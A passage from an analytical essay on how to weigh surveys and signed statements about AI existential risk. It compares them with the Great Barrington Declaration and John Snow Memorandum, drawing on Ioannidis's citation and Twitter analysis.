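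An audience at Harvard University shows how strong such selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the 2023 extinction question to people attending an event on AI risk. Before the event, their median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. The changed wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably reflects who chose to attend.

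The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a public poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, after warnings from industry figures. If those warnings shaped the answers, the poll partly measures how far the signers' message had spread, and counting it as a separate judgment on the danger would count the same opinions twice. A poll is much better evidence of public support for a policy, which is one of the Superintelligence Statement's two conditions for lifting its prohibition.

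O'Donovan and colleagues also compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public, in which 28% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, three times the share among researchers. Both groups chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

### A precedent from the COVID-19 pandemic

In autumn 2020, scientists signed two rival texts on how to handle COVID-19. The Great Barrington Declaration called for protecting people at high risk and was much more critical of lockdowns than the John Snow Memorandum. The memorandum replied that such targeted protection might not be achievable and that seeking herd immunity through natural infection was unethical. Both lists included thousands of names, and supporters of the memorandum often said that few scientists with strong credentials backed the declaration.

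*Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow* (Ioannidis, 2022) tested that claim by comparing the 47 original signers of the Great Barrington Declaration with the 34 original signers of the John Snow Memorandum. Ioannidis counted how many in each group were among the most-cited scientists in their field (roughly the top 2%) and how many Twitter followers they had.

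| Measure | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Original signers | 47 | 34 |
| Among the most cited | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| With a personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 (40%) | 34 (100%) |
| With more than 50,000 followers, April 2021 | 3 (6%) | 10 (29%) |

The two groups were almost equally eminent by this measure, but the memorandum's signers had a far larger audience. Ioannidis concluded that the declaration was not a fringe position and that Twitter may have made the memorandum look dominant. His figures refute the claim that no leading scientist supported the declaration, but they can't establish how common that support was, because only 36 of the well over 100,000 scientists he counted as highly cited were on either list of original signers.

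Ioannidis's study used a "Kardashian index", which compares a scientist's Twitter following with the number expected from their citations. The medical blogger Orac (2022) objected that the index had always been satire, and described Ioannidis as a supporter of the declaration. The index is a weak measure, but the counts in the table don't depend on it.

The precedent is most useful as a warning against relying on signers' eminence. Two groups with similar citation records signed opposing texts, so readers could not use those records to judge which strategy was right. AI has the same problem on a smaller scale, since Hinton and Bengio signed but LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not.

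Repeating Ioannidis's test on AI would require a list of opponents as well as signers, and none of the statements compared here provides one. An even better approach would be to show a random sample of AI researchers the exact text of the extinction statement and the Superintelligence Statement, then publish how many would refuse to sign each.
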